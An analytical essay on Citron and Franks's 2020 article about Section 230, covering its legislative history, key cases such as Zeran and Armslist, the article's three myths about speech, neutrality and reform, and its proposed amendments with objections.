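# Danielle Citron and Mary Anne Franks, "The Internet as a Speech Machine" (2020)

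## What Section 230 says and how courts have read it

*The Internet as a Speech Machine and Other Myths Confounding Section 230 Reform* (2020) is an article by two American law professors, Danielle Keats Citron and Mary Anne Franks, in the *University of Chicago Legal Forum*. It concerns Section 230, a 1996 US statute that shields platforms (here, any online services that carry users' content or transactions) from many lawsuits over what those users post. Citron and Franks argue that courts have applied the statute well beyond its purpose. They also argue that three myths have confused the debate over reform: that everything people do online is speech, that platforms must be politically neutral, and that any change to the law would reduce free speech. The article ends with four ways to change the statute.

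In 2020 Citron taught at Boston University and Franks at the University of Miami. Citron was vice president and Franks president of the Cyber Civil Rights Initiative, a non-profit that works against online abuse. Both had also advised members of Congress, so they wrote as participants in the dispute. They circulated a working paper in January 2020, a month before a Justice Department workshop on Section 230. The published text mentions Franks's part in that workshop, discusses an executive order of May 2020 and calls Kamala Harris the vice president-elect, so the last revisions were made in November or later.

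### Two rulings and a bad incentive

American defamation law is stricter with publishers than with distributors. A newspaper can be liable for a libel in its pages even if it did not know the statement was there. A bookstore, library or newsstand is liable only if it knew, or had reason to know, what it was passing on. In the early 1990s judges had to decide whether an online service was more like a publisher or a distributor.

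In 1991, a federal trial court in New York ruled that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for statements in a publication on one of its forums. CompuServe did not review the material before it went up. The court compared the company to a newsstand and found it not liable because it knew nothing of the statements. Four years later, a New York state judge reached the opposite result for CompuServe's competitor Prodigy. A securities firm, Stratton Oakmont, had sued over comments on Prodigy's "Money Talk" message board. Prodigy used screening software and had "Board Leaders" who deleted messages that broke its guidelines. The judge considered this editorial control and ruled that it made Prodigy a publisher.

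Together, the rulings penalized services for moderating. A service that moderated some of its boards risked liability for everything it missed, while one that never reviewed posts was fairly safe. The Prodigy judge saw this but, as Alan Rozenshtein (2024) recounts in *Interpreting the Ambiguities of Section 230*, expected the commercial rewards of a family-friendly service to outweigh the added legal risk.

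Representatives Christopher Cox, a Republican, and Ron Wyden, a Democrat, were concerned about the Prodigy ruling, which Cox called "backward", and drafted what became Section 230. In the Senate, James Exon had proposed a very different bill that made it a crime to transmit indecent material to minors. A conference committee combined the two in the Communications Decency Act, for reasons Rozenshtein finds unclear. The Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in 1997, but Section 230 survived.

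### The wording

Section 230, titled *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material* in the U.S. Code, has two protective clauses under a heading about "Good Samaritan" blocking and screening. Under Section 230(c)(1), courts may not treat a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of information that came from "another information content provider". Section 230(c)(2) rules out liability for action "voluntarily taken in good faith" to restrict material that the service considers obscene, excessively violent, harassing "or otherwise objectionable", even if the Constitution protects that material. It also covers those who give others the tools to filter. Section 230(c)(1) has no good-faith condition, and much of the later dispute is about that difference.

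An information content provider is anyone responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing a piece of content, so a platform that helps to develop a post loses Section 230's protection for it. The leading case, as the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024) explains, concerned Roommates.com, a site that made new users state their preferences about a roommate's sex, sexual orientation and children. Housing agencies sued under the Fair Housing Act. In 2008 the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, held that the site had helped to develop the answers by requiring them. The site kept its protection for an "Additional Comments" box where users wrote whatever they liked. The court's test was whether a site "contributes materially to the alleged illegality", so Section 230 can protect a site for one part of a page but not for another.

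Congress also wrote exceptions into Section 230. The law does not affect federal criminal law, intellectual property law or communications privacy law, and since April 2018 it has not blocked certain claims and charges over sex trafficking. States may enforce their own laws only where these are consistent with Section 230. None of the named exceptions covers an ordinary civil suit for negligence or invasion of privacy.

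### From Zeran to the do-nothing option

The first federal appeals court ruling on Section 230(c)(1) involved a very sympathetic plaintiff. In April 1995, six days after the Oklahoma City bombing, an unknown person used an America Online (AOL) bulletin board to advertise T-shirts with jokes about the attack. The post told buyers to ask for "Ken" at the home number of Kenneth Zeran, a Seattle man who had nothing to do with the post. Zeran complained to AOL the same day and kept calling as new posts appeared. By the end of the month he was getting an abusive call about every two minutes.

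In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), Zeran's lawyers argued that AOL could be liable as a distributor. Section 230(c)(1) mentions publishers but not distributors, and a distributor with notice of a libel is liable for it. Chief Judge J. Harvie Wilkinson answered that defamation law treats a distributor as one kind of publisher. Once AOL received a complaint, it had to decide whether to keep, edit or withdraw the post, as a publisher does. He concluded that the statute barred any suit over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions". Most other federal appeals courts adopted the same reasoning.

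Citron and Franks argue that such decisions extended a protection meant to reward moderation to platforms that do none. They blame state and lower federal courts in general. In *Written Testimony of Dr. Mary Anne Franks*, submitted to a House subcommittee, Franks (2024) traces the error to Zeran and explains it using Section 230's "Good Samaritan" heading. At common law, a passer-by has no duty to help an injured stranger, but one who tries to help and does it badly may have to pay damages. States passed Good Samaritan laws to remove that deterrent. Franks argues that such a law cannot encourage rescue if it gives the same protection to people who walk past.

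The article lists three kinds of platform that courts have protected:

- platforms that knew of users' illegal activity, refused to remove it and made sure that nobody could identify those users;
- platforms that solicited users to engage in tortious or illegal activity;
- platforms whose design made illegal activity more visible while keeping the perpetrators hidden.

Courts have even extended the shield to a marketplace for guns.

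Citron and Franks say the courts went beyond the statute's words, but they also say the overbroad reading arose because the drafters failed to make the shield explicitly conditional on responsible practices. These claims are in some tension, since the second implies that the wording is partly at fault. The courts look most open to criticism over the statute's history and heading, which are better evidence that protection was meant to be given in return for effort.

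Frank Easterbrook, a federal appeals judge, had made much the same complaint in *Doe v. GTE Corporation* (2003). Someone had hidden cameras in the locker rooms and showers of several college sports teams and sold the tapes through websites. The athletes sued GTE, a telecommunications company that hosted some of the sites. Easterbrook reasoned that if the prevailing reading of Section 230 were right, a host that filtered would be safe under Section 230(c)(2) and a host that did not would be safe under Section 230(c)(1). Since filtering costs money and drives off paying customers, hosts could be expected to "take the do-nothing option", which would be an odd result for a law with "Good Samaritan" in its heading.

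Easterbrook suggested two narrower readings. Under the first, Section 230(c)(1) is only a definition that determines who may claim the protection of Section 230(c)(2). Under the second, it blocks only claims that depend on treating the service as a publisher, chiefly defamation, and leaves states free to impose other duties. He adopted neither because the athletes lost anyway, since they could identify no state law that required a web host to protect strangers from its customers. The passage that critics of Section 230 like to quote therefore did not decide the case. The result also shows a limit to their argument, because the common law also let GTE do nothing without being liable. Without Section 230's protection for services, victims could bring their claims to court but would still need a legal duty to base them on. Citron and Franks accept this point when they discuss their own proposals.

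The Seventh Circuit returned to the question in 2008 in a housing discrimination suit against the classified-ads site Craigslist. It observed that Section 230(c)(1) "does not mention 'immunity'", found little support in the text for either side's reading, and ruled for Craigslist.

### The moral hazard argument

In economics, moral hazard means taking more risks because someone else will bear the consequences. Citron and Franks argue that this applies to platforms, which earn their money from advertising and so gain revenue from every click, like and share. Citing a 2019 dissent by Rohit Chopra, then a member of the Federal Trade Commission, they say people give more attention to material that is negative or new. Abuse is often both, so it draws traffic, and a platform that removes it loses that traffic and has to pay moderators.

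The article cites a 2017 Pew Research Center survey in which one in five US adults reported severe online harassment, such as stalking, threats of violence or sexual harassment. Some victims move, change jobs or change their names, and many close their accounts and stop speaking in public. In most industries, an injured person can sue a business that helped cause the harm and recover part of the cost. When Section 230 blocks the suit, the platform pays nothing, and a victim who asks it to remove something can't back the request with a threat to sue.

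This account of incentives is plausible, but it predicts more neglect than there has been. Citron and Franks themselves report that the dominant companies do moderate, under pressure from the European Commission, advocacy groups and advertisers. Facebook changed its position on pages that promoted rape after fifteen companies threatened to pull their ads. Rozenshtein points out more generally that a platform with no moderation would drive its users away, which is why the largest platforms spend hundreds of millions of dollars on it. Liability is one cost among several, and for a big company with a brand to protect it may not be the main one.

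The argument is much stronger for sites whose business is abuse. An advertiser boycott will not reform a revenge-porn site that has found advertisers who don't object to its content. The article cites a 2019 count by the firm Deeptrace Labs of nine websites devoted to deepfake pornography. All nine carried advertising, and together they held 13,254 fake videos, mostly of famous women who had not consented.

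Citron and Franks acknowledge that Section 230 has "without question" been valuable to innovation and expression, and they credit it with the rise of Facebook, Twitter and Reddit. But they argue that the country could have had these benefits with less harm, though they do not try to measure either the benefits or the harm.

### What else Congress wanted

Cleaning up the internet was certainly one of Congress's aims in passing Section 230, but all of this assumes it was the main one. The conference report names overruling the Prodigy decision as a specific purpose, but the statute also declares a policy of preserving a "vibrant and competitive free market" online, "unfettered by Federal or State regulation". Cox told the House in 1995 that the amendment had two purposes, to protect services that screen content and to keep the federal government from regulating content on the internet. If Congress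 had wanted only to undo the Prodigy ruling, it could have said that moderating some posts does not make a service the publisher of the rest. Instead, it ruled out treating services as the publishers of other people's posts, with no condition attached.

Wilkinson's opinion also makes a practical argument against holding platforms liable for posts once they have notice. Anyone who disliked a post could complain about it, and the platform would have to make a legal judgment on each of an enormous number of complaints. Since only keeping a post would carry a risk, platforms would delete lawful speech. They might also moderate less, because searching their own pages would give them the knowledge that made them liable. The Prodigy decision had discouraged moderation in the same way. This objection is the best reply to Citron and Franks because it starts from their own premise that Congress wanted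 platforms to moderate.

Rozenshtein doubts that it settles the matter. Platforms would still have commercial reasons to moderate, and the Congress that passed Exon's criminal penalties showed little determination to keep government away from online speech. The free-market language also does not fully support Wilkinson's reasoning. Cox's target in 1995 was a federal agency with "an army of bureaucrats", and Wilkinson went further by treating a private lawsuit as another form of government regulation.

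The sponsors' statements don't help much in interpreting the statute, because both camps can quote them. Citron and Franks cite Cox as saying that the original purpose was to clean up the internet, and Wyden as saying that companies were supposed to police their platforms responsibly in return for protection. Yet both men told Jeff Kosseff, the statute's leading historian, that Wilkinson had decided Zeran correctly. Rozenshtein concludes that the statute is ambiguous and that the evidence weighs somewhat against Zeran, which seems about right. That conclusion is weaker than the article's, but it still implies that judges chose the broad reading and that Congress could revise it.

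Citron and Franks differ a little over this history. In a footnote, they call the story of a well-meant law that courts later distorted "the most generous reading", and add that Franks is more skeptical than Citron of the idea that nobody could have seen the law's flaws in 1996.

Judges have recently begun to narrow Section 230's protection on their own. In 2022 the court that decided Zeran held that a claim treats a service as a publisher only if the claim is based on something improper in the content itself, and allowed a suit under the Fair Credit Reporting Act to go ahead. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ruled that Section 230 is a defense against liability and does not give immunity from being sued. Mike Masnick (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered*, objects that the statute's real benefit was getting bad cases dismissed as early as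 possible, before a defendant had spent much on lawyers.

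## The three myths: speech, neutrality and lost expression

Citron and Franks think both sides of the debate over Section 230 confuse the law with the First Amendment. The law's defenders believe free speech requires broad immunity for platforms, while many conservative critics see that immunity as a license for private censorship. Citron and Franks trace all three myths to this confusion.

### The internet as a speech machine

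The first myth is that everything people do online is speech. Citron and Franks trace it partly to Section 230's use of the terms "publisher" and "speaker", and to findings in which Congress praised the internet as a forum for political discourse. They grant that this view made some sense in 1996, when the internet was mostly text and noncommercial. Only 20 million American adults had access then, and they spent less than half an hour a month online. By 2019 there were 293 million American users, who also shopped, booked restaurants and looked for jobs online.

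In *Section 230 Is the Internet's First Amendment* (2019), an essay for the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Elizabeth Nolan Brown listed services that benefit from the law, including Airbnb, cloud storage companies and digital marketplaces. She meant the list to show the law's value, but Citron and Franks quote it to show how many of the businesses the law protects have little to do with speech.

Citron and Franks's next premise is that doing something through words does not turn it into speech. They rely on *Giboney v. Empire Storage & Ice Co.* (1949), in which a union of ice peddlers in Kansas City picketed a wholesaler to make it agree not to sell to nonunion peddlers. Missouri's antitrust law forbade such an agreement, and the union argued that its picketing was free speech. The Supreme Court ruled against the union, reasoning that a state may outlaw a course of conduct even if people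 carry it out partly "by means of language". When an act might express something, such as burning a draft card, courts first ask whether it is speech and then how far the Constitution protects it.

Those two questions correspond to a distinction between First Amendment coverage and protection, which Citron and Franks take from the legal scholar Frederick Schauer. Coverage is about whether an activity counts as speech for constitutional purposes, and protection is about how strongly the Constitution shields it if it does. In Schauer's words, the First Amendment "just does not show up" when two companies agree to fix prices. The companies may do nothing but talk, but their agreement is not covered, so a judge applies no First Amendment test to it.

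The First Amendment also does not give equal protection to all the speech it covers. In 1985 the Supreme Court gave a false credit report about a building contractor less protection than it gives statements on matters of public concern. Obscenity and incitement receive no protection.

Citron and Franks conclude that Section 230 lets platforms skip both inquiries. A platform that invokes the statute implicitly describes what happened as speech, and courts often accept that description without checking it. An offline business seeking First Amendment protection would have to argue for it. Citron and Franks therefore want platforms to show that speech is at issue before they can claim immunity under Section 230.

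The premises are mostly settled law, but the conclusion combines two very different demands. Citron and Franks ask platforms to show that the content is speech "and further that it is speech protected by the First Amendment". In her 2024 testimony, Franks also wrote that a platform should have to demonstrate "protected speech", but in the next sentence she asked only for "speech". Requiring platforms to prove that content is speech would be a modest change. Requiring them to prove that it is protected would leave Section 230 with almost no purpose, because a platform that can show that the Constitution already protects a post from the lawsuit doesn't need a statute as well. Platforms would also lose their immunity from most valid defamation claims, and a defamation ruling led Congress to pass the law. The argument is better if it asks only for proof that the content is speech.

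### A gun listing in Wisconsin

Their main example is the gun sale behind *Daniel v. Armslist, LLC*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2019. In October 2012 Zina Daniel Haughton obtained a restraining order against her husband, Radcliffe Haughton, who had assaulted her and threatened to kill her. The order barred him from possessing a gun for four years. He posted on Armslist.com, a classified-ads site for firearms, that he wanted a handgun with a high-capacity magazine "asap". He found a listing from a private seller, Devin Linn, met him in a McDonald's parking lot and paid $500 for a semiautomatic pistol and ammunition. The next day he went to the spa where his wife worked, killed her and two other people, wounded four more and shot himself. Zina's daughter, Yasmeen Daniel, was in the building.

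Daniel sued Armslist for negligence, among other claims, and based her case on the site's design. Buyers could filter out licensed dealers and see only private sellers, who do not have to run background checks in Wisconsin. The site did not require accounts. Users could flag a listing as a scam or overpriced, but not as illegal. Daniel alleged that Armslist designed these features to make illegal sales easier, and that it could have required names and addresses or checked that buyers were eligible.

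A trial judge dismissed the suit, an appeals court revived it, and the Supreme Court of Wisconsin dismissed it again with one dissent. At that stage the judges had to take Daniel's allegations as true. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote that the private-seller filter was a "neutral tool", meaning a feature with lawful uses, because private gun sales are lawful in Wisconsin. Section 230 permits the missing safeguards but does not require them. Since Section 230(c)(1) has no good-faith condition, it did not matter whether Armslist knew of illegal sales or even intended them. The court held that Daniel's complaint, although framed in terms of design, was that Armslist had published other people's advertisements and failed to screen them.

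Justice Ann Walsh Bradley dissented, arguing that Daniel was suing over the design and search functions, which Armslist alone had created, not over anything Linn had written. In *Wisconsin Supreme Court Fixes a Bad Section 230 Opinion*, Eric Goldman welcomed the result but called the majority's opinion "highly defense-favorable".

Citron and Franks object that a gun marketplace contributes nothing to political discourse or education, which are values Congress named in the statute. The opinion partly supports them, since Roggensack justified the immunity by the danger of chilling the "free exchange of information" without asking whether an offer to sell a pistol belonged to that exchange. But Citron and Franks also describe Armslist as taking "a cut of the profits" from sales. According to the court, the complaint alleged only that Armslist earned money from advertising, not that it took part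 in any sale. On that account, Armslist seems closer to a newspaper that runs classified ads than to a gun dealer.

A gun listing is an advertisement, and the Supreme Court has treated advertising as speech covered by the First Amendment since 1976. Advertising gets weaker protection than political speech, and none if it is misleading or proposes an illegal transaction. Linn's listing, however, offered a sale that was lawful on its face. The transaction was illegal because of who answered the listing. If Armslist had needed to show that the listing was speech, it probably could have, and it might well have shown that the speech was protected.

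Daniel would do better to argue, as Bradley did, that the suit was about the site's design and not the listing. Citron has argued elsewhere that claims about a platform's design concern its actions and not speech. That may be right, but this argument is separate from the one about the first myth, because it depends on what it means to treat someone as a publisher and would work even if every listing on the site were speech. Bradley also called the design "content" that Armslist had created, which would take it outside Section 230, but Armslist could then claim First Amendment coverage for the design itself.

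Defective goods are a better example than Armslist. Franks's testimony cites *Oberdorf v. Amazon.com*, in which a woman lost sight in one eye after a dog collar from a third-party seller broke and the leash sprang back at her. In 2017 a federal trial judge held that Section 230 barred her claims. Two years later an appeals panel partly disagreed and let her pursue Amazon as a seller, but the full court then vacated that decision. The collar injured her because it was badly made, regardless of what its listing said. Citron and Franks's argument is strong here, since a physical shop would have had no speech defense.

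### Why defenders want more than the First Amendment

Goldman and Brown agree that Section 230 protects more than the First Amendment does, and they think this is its main virtue. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, has written that courts use the statute to bar claims of negligence, false advertising and dozens of other kinds. Citron and Franks quote that passage to criticize the statute, while Goldman offers it as a reason why Section 230 is "better than the First Amendment".

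Brown reasons much as Wilkinson did in Zeran's case. She expects that a platform with only the First Amendment to protect it would delete whatever people complained about, because, like a bookstore, it could become liable after any complaint. She points to copyright, where Section 230 does not apply and, she says, platforms already give in too easily to takedown requests.

A person can reject the first myth, accepting that booking a room is not speech, and still want a shield wider than the Constitution's as a margin of safety for the speech that platforms carry. Citron and Franks refute the slogan that Section 230 is the internet's First Amendment, but they do less to weaken this argument for a wider shield. Their best reply is that a margin of safety for speech doesn't justify protecting a company that ships faulty dog collars.

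The coverage argument also does little for the victims who most concern Citron and Franks. Harassment, defamation and nonconsensual pornography consist largely of words and images, so a platform could usually show that they are covered. In many cases the Constitution does not protect them, but making the shield depend on constitutional protection would raise the problem of redundancy again. To reach these cases, Citron and Franks need a rule about how platforms behave, and most of their proposals are such rules.

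### Neutral platforms

The second myth is that a platform must be politically neutral to keep its immunity. Senator Ted Cruz said in 2018 that big technology companies enjoy immunity "on the assumption they would be neutral and fair". A 2019 bill by Senator Josh Hawley would have made large companies prove to the Federal Trade Commission every two years that their moderation was neutral. Representative Louie Gohmert proposed to limit immunity to platforms that show posts in chronological order. In May 2020, President Trump signed an executive order after Twitter added fact-checks to two of his tweets about mail-in ballots. The order called for withholding immunity from companies that promise an open forum and then censor certain viewpoints. President Biden revoked it a year later.

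Section 230 contains no neutrality condition. Hawley relied on the phrase "a true diversity of political discourse", but Brown points out that it comes from the preamble, where Congress described the internet in general. The operative text supports the opposite reading, since "otherwise objectionable" in Section 230(c)(2) is hardly a neutral standard. Cox has said that the law "nowhere, nowhere, nowhere" mentions neutrality.

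Citron and Franks also rely on the state action doctrine, under which the First Amendment binds the government and not private parties. A social network therefore owes its users no more freedom of speech than a bookstore owes its customers. In *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not bind even a private nonprofit that ran New York's public-access cable channels. Platforms also have speech rights of their own, including the right not to carry a message. Citron and Franks warn that if courts treated platforms as government actors or public parks, the platforms could not remove spam, deepfakes or people's home addresses.

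Citron and Franks worry about the power of platforms over expression. They note that because Section 230(c)(2) requires good faith, a user could sue over a removal made in bad faith if some other law gives grounds for a suit. In a footnote, Franks doubts that any legal theory entitles people to demand access to a private platform.

Citron and Franks say there is "no empirical basis" for the charge that platforms suppress conservative views. They cite an audit that Facebook commissioned from the former Republican senator Jon Kyl, whose interim report did not conclude that the company was biased. The report found that a ban on shocking images had led Facebook to reject anti-abortion ads about babies who survived premature birth, and Facebook then narrowed the ban. They also cite reports that right-wing posts dominate social media. This evidence is weaker than their wording suggests. The popularity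 of conservative posts shows that conservatives reach large audiences, but not that moderators apply the rules evenly, and the audit did not rule out bias. Their legal argument is unaffected, since a biased platform would have the same rights as a fair one.

The Supreme Court largely confirmed that argument in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Florida and Texas had passed laws in 2021 that restricted how large platforms could moderate, and the Texas law barred them from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The justices sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws might cover. But a majority of five explained that a platform engages in expression when it selects and arranges posts for a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere merely to get a better balance of views.

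*Moody* also bears on the first myth. The majority treated the arrangement of a feed as expression, which extended First Amendment coverage to some of what platforms themselves do and makes it harder to describe their design choices as mere conduct. But it also told the lower courts to consider other services separately, such as payments on Venmo and rides on Uber, because the answer for a news feed might not hold for them. Citron and Franks had asked for much the same activity-by-activity inquiry.

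### Speech lost and speech gained

The third myth is that any change to Section 230 would reduce free speech. Citron and Franks reply that the present law already reduces speech a great deal, because abuse drives people out of public life. Regulation that reduced abuse could therefore increase expression overall.

There is fair evidence that harassment silences people. In January 2017, Pew Research Center surveyed a nationally representative sample of 4,248 US adults for *Online Harassment 2017* (2017). Pew found that 41 percent had experienced online harassment and 66 percent had seen it happen to others. After witnessing harassment, 27 percent had held back from posting something and 13 percent had stopped using a service. These figures are self-reported and don't show what people held back. Still, when more than a quarter of adults hold back, a lot of speech is lost, even if much of it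 is trivial.

A later Pew survey of 10,093 adults again found that 41 percent had experienced online harassment. But the share reporting severe forms, such as stalking or physical threats, had risen from 18 to 25 percent, as IT-Online reported.

The survey gives less support to Citron and Franks's claim that harassers target women most. Cathy Young (2017), in *Men as Likely To Be Harassed Online as Women*, read the 2017 results as showing that harassment is not a gender issue. Both sides can find support in the data, because men and women may face similar amounts of harassment for different reasons. In the survey, 11 percent of women and 5 percent of men said that someone had targeted them because of their gender.

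Evidence that abuse silences people does not establish that a law would lead them to speak again. For that claim, Citron and Franks rely on Jonathon Penney's *Internet surveillance, regulation, and chilling effects online* (2017). In March 2014, Penney surveyed 1,212 people, about half of them women, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. He asked them to imagine several situations, including a new and vaguely worded law that made it a crime to harass or intimidate someone online, and to rate how each would change their behavior.

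Thirty-nine percent of respondents said the hypothetical law would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics online, and 47 percent expected no effect, so at most about 14 percent could have said they would speak more. The law deterred fewer people than government surveillance (62 percent) or a personal legal threat (75 percent), but on these numbers it discouraged far more people than it encouraged.

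The hopeful finding concerns only women's willingness to share things they had made, such as photos or blog posts. Penney measured the association between gender and being less willing to share using gamma, a statistic that runs from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no association. The result was −0.14, which means that women were less likely than men to say the law would inhibit them, not that they would share more than before. The association is weak on Penney's own scale, and he found no significant gender difference for speaking or searching. He acknowledges that the law may simply have deterred men more, and he calls for further research.

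Citron and Franks quote the more confident claim that regulating online abuse "may actually facilitate and encourage more speech" by women. Nearly the same words appear in the abstract of a companion essay, Penney's *Can Cyber Harassment Laws Encourage Online Speech?* (2018), but there Penney first concedes that such laws "likely have some dampening effect". Citron and Franks also cite *When Law Frees Us to Speak* (2019), in which Citron and Penney report new survey evidence that cyberharassment laws help women express themselves.

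Answers about a hypothetical law can show how people expect to react and allow a fair comparison between imagined threats, but they don't establish what people would do. Penney notes that stated and actual behavior often differ in privacy research. His respondents also imagined a criminal law aimed at users, whereas reforming Section 230 would change the liability of platforms. The effect on speech would then depend on what platforms chose to delete.

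The most serious objection is that a platform that fears lawsuits may remove lawful posts to be safe. Wilkinson warned of this in 1997, and Craigslist closed its whole personals section after Congress passed the sex-trafficking exception in 2018. In her testimony, Franks replies that newspapers, broadcasters and book publishers have always faced the risk of lawsuits without collapsing or retreating to bland, uncontroversial material.

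The reply answers the claim that liability would destroy controversial speech altogether, but not fully the worry about removal. A newspaper chooses a small number of articles, checks them in advance and has a stake in defending each one. A platform carries millions of posts by strangers and loses almost nothing by deleting any one of them. Newspapers also avoid the problem by turning most outsiders away, and an internet that did the same would have far fewer speakers.

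Franks's other example, universities, is a closer match because they can be held responsible for what their students do to each other. Under federal sex discrimination law, a university owes damages for harassment by students only if it knew of the harassment and responded with deliberate indifference. People on campuses still argue a great deal under that rule, although critics complain that administrators punish lawful speech to avoid trouble.

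## Four ways to change the law, and the objections to them

Citron and Franks offer a menu of changes to Section 230, which Congress could combine. They begin with the one they reject.

### Carve-outs and the sex-trafficking law

A carve-out removes Section 230's shield for only one named kind of harm or law. The article's example is the sex-trafficking exception. Citron and Franks call it SESTA, after the Senate bill, and date it to 2016, but Congress passed it in 2018 as part of a law usually known as FOSTA. That law made it a federal crime to run a platform with intent to promote or facilitate prostitution. It also extended the existing trafficking offense to "knowingly assisting, supporting, or facilitating" trafficking, and it removed the shield against certain state prosecutions and federal civil suits.

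Citron and Franks first object that liability under this law depends on what a platform knows. Moderators learn what users post, so a platform faces much the same dilemma that the Prodigy ruling created. It can delete everything to do with sex, or it can avoid looking at what users post. They report that platforms have done both.

Citron (2023) gives examples in *How to Fix Section 230*. Cloudflare, a web infrastructure company, dropped Switter, a social network that sex workers had used as a refuge, and Cloudflare's general counsel called FOSTA "a very bad law". After the authorities shut down the classified-ads site Backpage, replacement sites declared that they had taken Easterbrook's do-nothing option, with the notice "No Operator of this site reviews content".

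The benefits seem to have been small. The Government Accountability Office reported in June 2021 that federal prosecutors had found little use for the new crime. By Citron's count, they had brought only two cases under it, and one defendant was acquitted of that charge. Prosecutors could already bring racketeering and money-laundering charges. Citron reports no state prosecutions, and says the online sex trade scattered across more sites, some of them abroad, without shrinking.

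Citron and Franks also object that carve-outs rank some harms above others. Congress would have to keep adding carve-outs as new harms appeared, which would be difficult for a deadlocked legislature.

FOSTA is good evidence against vague carve-outs but weaker evidence against carve-outs in general. Citron blames much of FOSTA's failure on its drafting, which has left courts disagreeing about what a victim must prove. The exception for intellectual property has lasted since 1996, although Brown's complaint about copyright takedowns suggests it also leads to the removal of some lawful speech.

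### From "information" to "speech"

Citron and Franks first recommend changing "any information" to "any speech" in Section 230(c)(1), which bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of material that came from another information content provider. The change would write into the law their demand that platforms show that speech is at issue.

The amendment doesn't settle whether "speech" means everything the First Amendment covers or only what it protects. The wording suggests the broader reading, since it doesn't mention protection, but elsewhere in the article Citron and Franks also call for proof that the speech is protected. That stricter reading would make Section 230's shield nearly redundant. At most, it would let a judge dismiss the case at the outset, and even that is doubtful because protection often depends on disputed facts, such as whether an accusation is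 true.

Neither reading does much to address the Armslist sale, because the seller's listing advertised a sale that was lawful on its face. The two readings would differ over a listing that openly invited buyers who could not legally own a gun, since that would be speech but not protected speech. The buyer's post is harder to judge, because a court order barred him from having a gun but nothing in the post showed that. If the judge had to look beyond the words of the post, she could not end the case early.

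The change would matter more for payments, bookings and defective goods, where the claim has little to do with what anyone said.

### Excluding Bad Samaritans

Another option is to keep the shield for most platforms and take it away from the worst. Citron and Franks list several tests for doing this and do not choose among them:

- Geoffrey Stone, a law professor at the University of Chicago, suggested excluding services that "deliberately leave up unambiguously unlawful content" that clearly does serious harm.
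- Citron's 2014 book *Hate Crimes in Cyberspace* supported excluding sites that encourage illegality or mainly host it.
- A deliberate indifference test would exclude platforms that know of unlawful content or conduct and choose to do nothing.
- An inducement test, borrowed from copyright and trademark law, would exclude platforms that solicited or induced the unlawful content.

The Candid Forum, a site where users share photos taken up women's skirts, would probably fail all these tests. Citron describes the site in her 2023 article. Every page carries a cartoon of men in camouflage watching women on a beach through binoculars.

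The dating app Grindr is a harder case. Matthew Herrick's former partner set up fake profiles that presented him as seeking strangers to act out rape fantasies, and harassers found him at home and at work. Herrick alleged that Grindr received more than 100 emails about this and did nothing to stop it. *Reasonableness as Censorship* (Armijo 2020) recounts that the courts held that Section 230 barred his claims. Grindr had not asked for the profiles and does not mainly host illegal material, so it would keep its immunity under the inducement and "mainly host" tests. A test of deliberate indifference would remove that immunity if Herrick's account is right. Stone's test would remove it only if the profiles were unambiguously unlawful.

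Tests that depend on knowledge share some of FOSTA's problem, because a platform can't be deliberately indifferent to something it never noticed. The problem is smaller here, since a platform that learns of abuse and acts on it keeps its immunity, and a victim's complaint gives notice even to a platform that never moderates. But complaints can be false, which was Wilkinson's worry in Zeran's case. Stone's word "unambiguously" best addresses that worry, because a platform would risk nothing by keeping a post whose legality was in real doubt.

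The SHIELD Act of 2019, which Franks helped to draft and Citron supported, used a narrower test. The bill would have made it a federal crime to share intimate images without consent. Section 230 does not block federal criminal law, so the bill contained its own protection for platforms. A provider would lose that protection only if it intentionally solicited, or "knowingly and predominantly" distributed, images it actually knew to be illegal. A large social network could ignore every complaint and keep its protection, because such images would be a tiny part of what it carried. That leniency is easier to defend in a criminal law than in a rule about who can sue.

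### Reasonable steps

The last option goes furthest and would make the protection of Section 230(c)(1) conditional, as Citron and Benjamin Wittes proposed in 2017. The article's version would protect a service only if it took "reasonable steps" against those unlawful uses that clearly do other people serious harm. The 2017 version applied to all unlawful uses.

A court would judge the platform's practices "writ large" rather than its handling of one post. It would look at the practices that deal with the kind of harm in the suit, so a good spam filter would not help a site sued over intimate images. The court would also consider the platform's size and the volume of posts. Citron and Franks expect a blog with a few posts a day to answer complaints immediately, which a network with millions of posts could not do. But both could use software to catch material they had already found to be unlawful.

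Citron and Franks work through an imaginary case against a porn site with hundreds of thousands of videos. The site's terms ban nonconsensual pornography and the posting of people's contact details. Someone posts a woman's nude photo and home address anyway. Strangers come to her house at night demanding sex, and one of them breaks in. She reported the post immediately, but the site did nothing for three weeks. She sues for public disclosure of private facts and for negligently enabling a crime.

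The site asks the judge to dismiss the case under Section 230. It presents a clear policy and a procedure for reporting abuse, admits that it was too slow this time, and says its practices are generally reasonable. But it offers no evidence that it moderates anything. Citron and Franks conclude that the judge would probably let the case continue, because the site can't show a systematic process for considering complaints. The woman would still have to prove her claims.

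This case is easy because the site has little evidence that its practices are reasonable. Suppose instead it had removed almost every such image within a day and missed only hers. Its practices as a whole would be reasonable, so it would keep its immunity and she would recover nothing from it, although her injury would be the same. A rule that judged each failure separately would help her, but it would also come close to making platforms liable for all the harm their users cause.

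### Would the condition work?

Goldman calls the proposal a "radical change that would destroy Section 230". He expects it to make litigation less predictable and to require long, expensive inquiries into how a platform behaved. Citron and Franks reply that judges already apply reasonableness standards in many areas of law, from negligence to the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches.

That answers the objection about vagueness but not the one about cost. In the porn-site example, the site supports its motion to dismiss with evidence, but judges deciding such a motion normally take the plaintiff's factual claims as true and do not weigh evidence. Citron later conceded that the 2017 proposal "would preclude early dismissals", because plaintiffs would dispute whether the steps were reasonable and a jury would have to decide.

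In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Manne, Sperry and Stout (2023) support a duty of care and would accept the loss of some lawful speech in return for less illegal activity. But they warn that few platforms, if any, could survive the litigation that an open-ended duty might bring, so they would add procedural reforms to let only strong cases past a motion to dismiss.

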